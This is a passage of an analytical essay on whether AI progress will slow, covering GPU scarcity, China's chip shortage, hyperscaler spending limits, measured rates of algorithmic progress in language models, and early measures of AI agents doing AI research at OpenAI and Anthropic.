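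Chips are scarce. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, even though new chips offered better value. Growth in the computing power sold has also slowed, from about 6× a year in 2023 to 2.5× since. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

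### China's electricity and its shortage of chips

China has plenty of electricity, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) suggests that its huge expansion of power supply could help it narrow the AI gap with the United States. But US export controls restrict its access to advanced chips. The Chinese chipmaker Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows how much these restrictions matter.

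Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the site's capacity from satellite images. They counted and measured the rooftop cooling units, worked out how much heat these could remove, and inferred how much power the computers inside could draw. They used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips filled the buildings. Three of the four main buildings appear to be running, with about 113,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips.

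That is equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres, but it has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *Trends in AI* gives a higher figure for Colossus 2, 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which would put Horinger at about 5% of its capacity.

Horinger also needs more electricity than OpenAI's data centres for the same amount of computing. Its operating buildings have 170 megawatts of power for computers, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. OpenAI's data centres had about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2025. Cheap, plentiful power can make up for inefficient chips, but not for a shortage of them. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce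 roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

Memory is a large part of the problem. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 in 2028 as Chinese production grows. But over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should widen from nearly three times to nine. Price-performance is a poor guide to what a particular country can build, because not every country can buy the chips it describes.

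### When spending can no longer multiply

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle do much of the building. The Next Web (2026) reports an Epoch AI estimate that their capital spending has been growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23%. On that trend, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, had already fallen from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year. The five companies have turned to investors, and Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reports $255 billion in new shares and debt by June, more than twice the total for all of 2025.

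So far, investors have supplied the money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined the AI company Anthropic's expansion and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on compute was still growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3× a year.

This pace seems much harder to sustain into the 2030s. OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so they can still grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the two companies start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. They reach about 80% within five years, and after that they can grow only as fast as the total.

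Sustaining 4× growth from that point would require more than doubling the industry's capital spending every year. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027, doubling it yearly would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, or nearly 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

Longer training runs can fill the gap only temporarily. A developer that starts a very long run commits to the chips and methods available at the time, and a rival that starts later with better ones can overtake it. Epoch AI estimates that runs stop being worthwhile beyond about nine months, and that training runs for leading models will reach that length around 2027 (range 2025 to 2029). Once runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year unless developers added extra chips to compensate.

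The effect of slower spending follows from the decomposition, with price-performance still improving at 1.49× a year:

| Growth in training spending per year | Growth in training compute per year | Time to a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5× (recent trend) | 5.2× | 17 months |
| 1.7× (the five companies' capital spending) | 2.5× | 2.5 years |
| None | 1.49× | 5.8 years |

In the last case, training compute would grow only as fast as price-performance, the trend that Moravec and Kurzweil extended. AI progress could slow less than compute growth, because better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given result. Epoch AI does not expect a sudden halt. Even if spending on new chips stayed flat, the total stock of chips would grow for years, and developers could keep training new models on the compute they already had.

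## How fast AI algorithms improve

If growth in training compute slows, AI progress will depend more on better algorithms. The argument's second premise is that algorithms improve slowly, or at least not exponentially. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made a well-known case for this in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011.

### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves were responding to Kurzweil, who expected machines to far surpass human intelligence by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks their reasoning into steps, including the premise that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. The software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from a way to duplicate brains, or from building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected none of these by 2045.

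Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake. The closer scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find, so the brain gets harder to understand as knowledge grows. Kurzweil had described technology in the opposite way. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes him as writing that there is "even exponential growth in the rate of exponential growth." Allen and Greaves thought AI research had run into similar trouble, with programs that did well in a narrow area but gave nonsensical answers outside it.

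Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that month. He argued that the brain's design must be simpler than it looks, because the human genome compresses to tens of millions of bytes and the brain repeats the same patterns many times. He also denied that software lags behind hardware. His example was a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors and better algorithms together produced this 43-million-fold speedup, contributing factors of roughly 1,000 and 43,000 respectively.

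The planning example is good evidence that people can find much faster ways to solve a problem they already know how to solve. But it is weak evidence about the problem that worried Allen and Greaves, which nobody knew how to solve. The genome is weak evidence too, because a short design can still take a long time to discover. However, the complexity brake applies mainly to understanding the brain, and AI developers have made a lot of progress without understanding it.

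Wirth's law, which people sometimes cite as further evidence that software stagnates, is about bloated programs rather than algorithms. Niklaus Wirth, who designed the programming language Pascal, wrote in 1995 that software gets slower more rapidly than hardware gets faster, and credited the remark to Martin Reiser. He complained that vendors kept adding features customers didn't need, and that faster computers hid the inefficiency. He helped build a lean system called Oberon to show that much smaller programs could do the same work. Extra features can make a word processor open slowly, but they don't make the best known method for sorting a list or training a network any worse.

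### Efficiency, higher ceilings and new abilities

Software can improve in at least three ways. It can become more efficient, getting the same result with less compute. A new method can give better results than the old one could reach with any amount of compute, as with the large neural networks in Ng's graph. Software can also gain a new ability, such as when a program that could only translate is replaced by one that can also answer questions about the text.

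Almost all the measurements compare how efficiently older and newer methods reach the same level of performance, so they leave out anything the older method could never do. Allen and Greaves could therefore accept every measured gain and still say that the software for human-level AI was missing.

### Measurements before language models

Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) covers areas including game playing, factoring large numbers and machine learning. Gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, and they mostly came in small steps.

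*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reviews several later studies of this kind. In one, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran 2019 programs for solving large logic puzzles on computers from 1999, and programs from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. Both combinations solved about the same number of puzzles, so twenty years of better software had helped about as much as twenty years of better hardware. However, progress varied widely between algorithms. Sherry and Thompson examined over 100 families of algorithms and found that, for problems with a million items, 30–43% had improved faster than hardware, while many others had stagnated.

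In deep learning, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained published image-recognition networks and found that matching the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading network of 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, which means the compute needed halved about every 16 months. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same seven years. Erdil and Besiroglu later used a statistical method on image recognition and estimated that the compute needed halved every nine months.

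Dorner found that the amount of practice reinforcement learning programs needed to reach a given score on Atari games and simulated robot tasks halved every 5 to 18 months. This measure is closer to Ng's complaint that machines need too much experience. The programs still learned one game or one movement at a time, so we can infer little from this about how quickly a machine could learn an unfamiliar job.

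### A halving every eight months

The best-known estimate for language models, by Ho and colleagues, is based on a measure called loss. A language model reads a text one token (a word or part of one) at a time and gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next. The loss, L, is the average of −ln p over the text, so better predictions mean a lower loss. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is e^L. A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

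A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from the size of the network and the amount of data. Ho and colleagues started from a standard one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from past models. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large network and endless data.

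This formula has no date in it, so a network trained in 2013 and one trained in 2023 would get the same loss from the same N and D. To allow for better methods, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow each year:

effective N = N × e^(a × years), effective D = D × e^(b × years)

If a is positive, a network of a given size performs as well as a larger one would have in the base year. Likewise, if b is positive, training on a given amount of data works as well as training on more data would have. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the network's size and D is the amount of data, so reductions in the two multiply. If the required size and the required data each halved every 16 months, the required compute would halve every eight months.

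They fitted the formula to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, using published and new results on three standard collections of text. In their preferred version, the compute required halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They compared around 90 versions of the formula, and the ten that best predicted the results of models left out of the fit gave a median halving time of 7.8 months.

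Small differences in the halving time become enormous over a decade:

| Halving time | Gain per year | Gain in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months (fast end of the interval) | 6.3× | 107 million× |
| 8 months | 2.8× | 33,000× |
| 14.3 months (slow end of the interval) | 1.8× | 340× |
| 24 months (Moore's law) | 1.4× | 32× |

Even at the slow end of the interval, the efficiency gain after ten years is ten times the gain from Moore's law. If the second premise means that algorithms become more efficient only slowly, it is false for language models. But the interval is far too wide for a precise forecast, since after ten years the gains at its two ends differ by a factor of about 300,000.

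Compute still mattered more than algorithms over this period. Ho and colleagues extrapolated their trend and estimated that better algorithms gave a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, while the compute that developers actually used grew about a million-fold. Together these multiplied effective compute by about 22 billion. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for about 58% of that growth and algorithms for 42%. A separate analysis averaged each factor's contribution to lower loss and attributed 60–95% to compute and data.

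### Weak points in the estimate

Nobody has observed the 22,000-fold gain between any two models in the data, partly because early researchers never trained language models with huge amounts of compute. Some improvements help only at large scale, so modern methods may not let a tiny network match a big one from 2014.

A second difficulty is that developers tend to adopt better methods and bigger computers at the same time, which makes it hard to separate their effects on the loss statistically. This is one reason the confidence interval is so wide. Researchers may also have switched over the years to tests that make their models look better, though Ho and colleagues think the gains are too large for that to explain.

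The formula also treats nearly every improvement as an efficiency gain. Ho and colleagues usually left out E because they could not estimate it reliably from their data, and they report that including it made little difference to the halving time. Without E, though, the formula implies that the methods of 2012 could have reached any loss, given enough compute. It therefore cannot represent a new method reaching a loss that was impossible with older ones. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which better methods change the exponents α and β, so that the benefit of extra compute grows over time. These fitted the data nearly as well, so the evidence can't really distinguish methods that reach the same result with less compute from methods that scale better.

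The estimate also combines the effects of better training methods and better data. A model trained on carefully chosen text needs less of it, and the formula counts this reduction as algorithmic progress.

### Better data or better networks

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran experiments to separate the effect of better data from that of better networks and training methods. They combined public training recipes from 2019 to 2025, each with the network design and settings of its year, with public collections of text from the same years. They trained small models on these combinations, using up to 10^19 FLOP each, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better networks and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7.

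The two kinds of gain were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44, which matches Hernandez and Brown's figure only by coincidence. A 44-fold gain in six years means the compute needed halved about every 13 months. That is slower than eight months but within Ho and colleagues' interval.

One could defend the second premise by arguing that filtering web pages is not a new idea about intelligence, so only improvements to networks and training methods should count. By that narrow definition, algorithms for small models improved more slowly than hardware. They improved by a factor of 3.7 in six years, while Moore's law would have given a factor of eight.

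I would not put too much weight on this, however,

 because better networks did more than save compute. Patel and Han argue that their main contribution was to make much larger training runs possible at all, which a test of efficiency in small models cannot register. They also suspect that careful filtering matters less for large networks, which have capacity to spare for mediocre text.

Progress has been much faster in a long-running public contest, where entrants compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the least time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The hardware stays the same, so any gain comes from software. Training time fell 31-fold between May 2024 and March 2026, halving every four and a half months, according to 4o4-ai's *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*, which summarises a note by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. But the entrants tuned everything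 to this one small task, and the public record contains only the ideas that worked.

Some higher estimates are fragile. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* examines how fast later developers match an earlier model's ability with less compute. A critic objected that its detailed results range from barely more than 1 to over 19,000, and to more than 10^16 with one extra model included. That spread is too wide for the method to establish the rate.

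### The falling cost of a given score

Another measure of progress is the price customers pay for a given result. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching particular scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. Over three years, that cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

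The rate varies with the task. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics, but 7- to 10-fold for game-based puzzles.

These figures concern the cost of running a model, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated the compute needed to train one. They also combine three things:

fall in cost = better chips × better software × changes in pricing

Chip performance per dollar has been rising about 1.49-fold a year. Dividing the 13-fold change by 1.49 leaves a factor of 8.7, which must come from software and pricing. The software improvements include smaller networks that perform as well as larger ones, faster ways of running networks, and models that reach an answer in fewer steps.

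The effect of pricing is harder to isolate, but it helps to consider how long ago each score was first reached. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competitors catch up. If most of that premium has gone after two years, the 4.7-fold rate reflects technical progress better than the 13-fold rate. Dividing 4.7 by 1.49 to account for better chips leaves about 3.2-fold a year for software, close to the 2.8-fold implied by a halving every eight months. The agreement is encouraging but rough, because developers may also lose interest in older scores and improve the software for them more slowly.

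Prices can also fall because investors are subsidizing them. Nils Lehr, commenting on the article, pointed out that AI companies have made large losses while cutting prices, and expected the curve to be much flatter with those losses added back. Cheaper hardware can't explain much of this year's fall, though. GPU rental prices rose early in 2026, and in November *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reported that token prices and GPU rental prices had moved in opposite directions during the year.

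### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published data previously unavailable to outsiders on the loss of OpenAI's base models, meaning models after pretraining but before any later training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining and that other techniques mainly harness it. He wants companies to use this loss in shared safety standards.

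Thirteen models since GPT-3.5 have been tested on the same text from OpenAI's codebase, which the company had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed these figures for METR. They plotted each model's loss against its release date and fitted two straight lines, which met at a breakpoint in February 2026. The loss dropped by about 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit.

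Scaling laws make this surprising. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error that training can still remove by a fifth. The first increase takes that error from 1 to 0.8, and the second only to 0.64. So if compute and efficiency grow exponentially at a steady rate, the loss should fall more and more slowly. Something changed at OpenAI in 2026, but we cannot tell from the loss alone whether it was better algorithms, better data or more compute.

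In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) proposes an unexciting explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had described a model from about March 2026 in much the same terms. Once the problems were fixed, the company could use the computing power it had built up in the meantime for several larger training runs in quick succession.

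The data fit this explanation quite well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The drop of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is about as large as the whole decline along METR's first line, so the loss was flat for most of the slow period, and any recovery would look steep by comparison. Averaged over both periods, METR's two lines fall by a little under 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier rate. If gw is right, that average is a better basis for prediction than the slope since February.

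The measurements are also open to doubt. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Another worry is that newer models train more heavily on code, which would improve their results on a test made of code. Ivanov checked this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using models with public weights, and found that testing on code, web pages or mixed text made little difference, although OpenAI's models could differ.

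Pachocki, at OpenAI, also thinks a rapid series of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that AI would contribute to the discoveries. This is plausible, since AI has already produced new results in mathematics, but it can't be inferred from the 2026 data.

### Progress that pretraining loss misses

OpenAI's models became far more useful during the three years in which their pretraining loss did not improve. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, yet Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which taught o3 to work through a problem in steps before answering. Pretraining loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it doesn't measure the effect of the reinforcement learning that follows. Kaplan (2026) stressed this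 limitation when he published Anthropic's own loss curve in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He used each model's release date and its base model's loss to predict its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best models with public weights gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress came from something other than better text prediction. Not all of that half is software, because reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question.

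The same distinction may explain why OpenAI's loss curve bends sharply in 2026 while two broad indexes of capability do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis, from a note of 5 December, that models differ in how well they use several output tokens. A model that is good at building on its own intermediate steps can score highly without being especially good at predicting the next token.

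Reasoning is the best recent candidate for a new ability rather than a more efficient version of an old one. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares four measures of capability, and three of them began rising faster at about the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, built from an unusual set of machine-learning tasks, rose in a straight line throughout. It allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The acceleration may therefore be strongest on the kinds of tasks developers chose to train for.

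Allen and Greaves would have had trouble foreseeing this shift in 2011, and nobody could have predicted it from an eight-month halving time either. It happened within a few months, after years of work on language models, which shows that new abilities can arrive quickly. But we can't calculate a doubling time from a single shift, so we can't use it to predict when the next one will come.

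## Whether progress in algorithms depends on hardware

Hardware and algorithms are separate curves in the argument and in most of the measurements. Effective compute, for example, is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. This assumes that a new method saves the same share of compute at every scale, from a toy network trained on a laptop to a leading model trained on 100,000 chips. If larger computers save a larger share, some of the progress that researchers have credited to algorithms came from hardware.

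### Small gains on small networks

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the individual inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated. They began with ablation, which means removing improvements from a system to see how much worse it gets. They trained small transformers, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. The components included the rule each unit uses to turn its sum into an output, the method for tracking word order, and the optimiser, the exact procedure for adjusting the weights.

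Most of these changes saved less than half of the compute, and the choice between common schedules for the training step size made almost no difference. Gundlach and colleagues then compared a modern transformer, with all the improvements, to an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading design for language before Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, whereas a transformer can compare each token directly with every earlier one. The modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. Multiplying the separate gains would give a 21.7-fold saving, so the improvements partly overlap.

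They used published estimates for three other improvements: a factor of 2 for "mixture of experts" networks, which use only some of their weights on each token, about 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. These bring the total to 76, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained. The estimate for data may be too low, since Patel and Han measured a 12-fold gain from data between 2019 and 2025. But replacing the 3 with 12 would raise the total only to about 300.

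### How a gain can grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues think most of the missing factor comes from methods whose advantage increases with compute. They trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and fitted a scaling law to each design:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, A is a constant, and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no network could remove on this text. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. A tenfold increase in compute therefore removes 19% of the transformer's loss above 1.9 but only 14% of the LSTM's. To match what a transformer gains from ten times as much compute, an LSTM needs about 24 times as much, because 10^(0.093/0.067) ≈ 24. The LSTM's disadvantage more than doubles with each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as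 the transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

A transformer without the main later improvements had an exponent of 0.089, close to that of a modern transformer. Those improvements therefore save roughly the same share of compute at any size.

The other gain that grows with scale came from changing how compute is divided between network size and training data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, recommended using most of any extra compute to train a larger network. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that network size and data should grow at the same rate, a rule called Chinchilla scaling after the model DeepMind trained with it. When the total amount of compute is large, following the older rule wastes more compute as that total grows.

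Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for training budgets in 2023:

| Source of the gain | Reduction in compute needed | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else in the reconstruction | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total since 2012 | about 3,360× | 100% |

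The total is equivalent to 2.1× a year, compared with Ho and colleagues' 2.8×. It is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, many small inventions not tested here, or errors in the exponents could explain the difference.

A researcher who kept training networks with 10^16 FLOP would have gained only about 20-fold from all these inventions, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law gives in ten years. For people with the biggest computers, the gain from the same published inventions was about a hundred times larger than the gain from Moore's law.

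The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on which older method researchers choose for comparison. Suppose a company trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year with more compute. Compared with an LSTM, its efficiency appears to rise 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind at each new size. Compared with an ordinary transformer, it stays twice as efficient, so the measured growth rate is zero. Growing compute budgets can therefore make algorithmic progress look exponential even when there are no new algorithms.

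The size of the effect is very uncertain. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million weights and took roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train, so the extrapolation covers a factor of more than 60,000. Varying the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives a total gain between 485-fold and about 36,000-fold, and another version of this check gives a far wider range. In every version, though, most of the gain comes from the two changes whose benefits grow with scale. A bigger worry is that few people have studied how to train large LSTMs well. A better training recipe might narrow the gap, and finding one for transformers took years.

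The study ends in 2023, before reasoning models, but it supports a narrower version of the second premise, that algorithms improved slowly at a fixed, small amount of compute. The rapid progress that Ho and colleagues found seems to have needed growing amounts of compute. If so, slower growth in compute would slow algorithmic progress too. One invention accounts for most of the gain, which also supports Ng's remark that nobody can predict a breakthrough.

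### Why some ideas win

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in his March 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that cheaper computing decides which ideas succeed. In 70 years of AI research, he wrote, general methods that can use more computation had beaten methods that relied on researchers' own knowledge. A chess program that searched through enormous numbers of moves defeated the world champion in 1997, while many researchers were still trying to write down how good players think. General methods had already begun to succeed in speech recognition, where statistical methods won a competition in the 1970s, and they later succeeded in computer vision too.

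According to Sutton, researchers usually work with a fixed amount of computing power, so building in knowledge is the quickest way to improve a program. But computing power soon becomes much cheaper, and search and learning can make good use of the extra power while the specialised program can't. Sutton found the lesson bitter because researchers keep having to relearn it.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied the same month that people were still building their own knowledge into learning systems. The networks that transformed image recognition, for example, work partly because their designers built in the fact that a cat is still a cat when it moves across the picture. Gundlach and colleagues' results strengthen this objection. LSTMs and transformers are both general learning methods, and neither contains rules of grammar, yet at 2023 budgets LSTMs needed hundreds of times as much compute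 as transformers to perform equally well. Sutton's lesson is a good guide to the kind of method that will win, but nobody could have derived the transformer from it in 2016. The lesson is also compatible with Ng's claim, since the "significantly different algorithms" that he thought necessary might also be general learning methods.

Sutton treats computing power as something any general method can use, but Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that the available hardware favours some methods over others. An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the existing chips and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker's main example of an idea that lost for decades is neural networks. Researchers had the standard method for computing weight adjustments by the 1960s and applied it to image networks in 1989. But ordinary processors handled instructions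 largely one at a time and had to wait for data from memory, which made deep networks impractical to train. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which were made for video games, solved this problem. Google's cat-recognition system of 2012, from the project Ng founded, used 16,000 processor cores. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Hooker thinks the hardware lottery continues because companies now design chips around the matrix multiplications that today's networks perform. A new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two or three years to develop, so manufacturers design for methods that already have a market. Capsule networks, an unusual architecture meant to fix weaknesses in standard image networks, were hard to train on such chips.

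This matters for the first premise because, if general intelligence needs a very different method, better AI chips could even make it harder for that method to compete.

The hardware lottery is hard to test. Hooker acknowledges that nobody can easily find out whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and many failed ideas were bad anyway. The transformer looks like an idea that benefited from the hardware lottery, because it can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which suits GPUs well. But Gundlach and colleagues measured its 352-fold advantage in operations rather than hours, so the figure excludes any benefit from running faster on a given chip. This suggests that the transformer was also the better idea. Its fit with GPUs may still have helped indirectly, since researchers put far more effort into tuning the design that ran well.

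### Compute as an ingredient of research

Researchers also need compute to find out which ideas work. An improvement that grows with scale may look unimpressive in a small test, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods might even do worse than existing ones until trained at large scale. A company with many talented researchers but few chips could miss such methods.

Economists describe this kind of dependence with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. A common one for AI research is

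R = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where R is research output, K is the compute available for experiments, L is the labour of researchers (human or AI), and a is the weight of compute. The number ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If compute becomes 1% more expensive relative to labour, a company that wants the same research at the lowest cost cuts its ratio of compute to labour by σ%.

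Suppose that compute and labour have equal weight (a = 0.5), that both start at 1, and that AI then multiplies the labour by 100 while compute stays fixed. If the two substitute easily, with σ = 2 and so ρ = 0.5, output rises about 30-fold:

R = (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × √100)² = 5.5² ≈ 30

This would be a world where researchers can make up for missing chips by thinking harder, testing ideas on small networks and stopping bad experiments early. If compute is a bottleneck, with σ = 0.5 and so ρ = −1, output does not even double:

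R = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100) ≈ 1.98

Unlimited labour would only bring output to 2, because in this case every idea needs a big experiment and the extra researchers have to wait for the computer. At σ = 1, the Cobb–Douglas case, output would rise tenfold.

Estimates disagree about whether compute and labour are substitutes or complements in AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) fits two versions of the formula to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute and labour were substitutes in the basic version. They were complements in the other, which accounts for full-size tests needing more compute as leading models grow, so a shortage of compute would hold research back. Gundlach and colleagues' findings support the second version, at least for inventions like the transformer, because small experiments understate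 what such inventions can do. But four companies over eleven years provide very little data, and AI systems weren't doing much of the research at any of them.

This parameter is important in the debate about a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without any new chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's view that there was "no good estimate" of it. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses the Cobb–Douglas case with two-thirds of the weight on compute. Extra labour then counts for only a third as much as it would without the bottleneck, which brings the return to research effort below 1, the level at which each round of improvements would lead to an equally fast next round. The paper proposes giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets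 and measuring how much they discover, which would be far more informative than fitting curves to the history of a few companies.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* presents a more optimistic view of algorithmic progress on fixed hardware. It argues that the limited number of parallel experiments and the months needed to train each new model are real obstacles, but that both have plausible workarounds.

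### AI systems that do AI research

When AI systems do the research, labour also depends on hardware, because those systems run on chips. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's heaviest users already spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's agents complete tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

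These are impressive gains for seven months. They don't show as clearly how much faster research has become, partly because people decide which tasks to give an agent, and choosing better tasks can raise the success rate even if the agents don't improve. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), warned in September that overall progress would probably not keep up with its measures of activity. By then agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human work, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports. Each researcher who ran experiments was also running more of them than ever. However, eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the company also had much more compute, so it is hard to tell how many of the extra experiments the agents made possible.

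Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from below 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of compute. Claude models rated who had led each piece of work, so the figure depends on their judgement. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor such measures.

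The share of the work that Claude leads is also a poor measure of how much it speeds up the work. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, all the work would take 74% as long, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. The true speed-up could be much larger, because Claude also helps with the work that people lead, or smaller, if the tasks it leads matter less.

### METR's estimate of the speed-up

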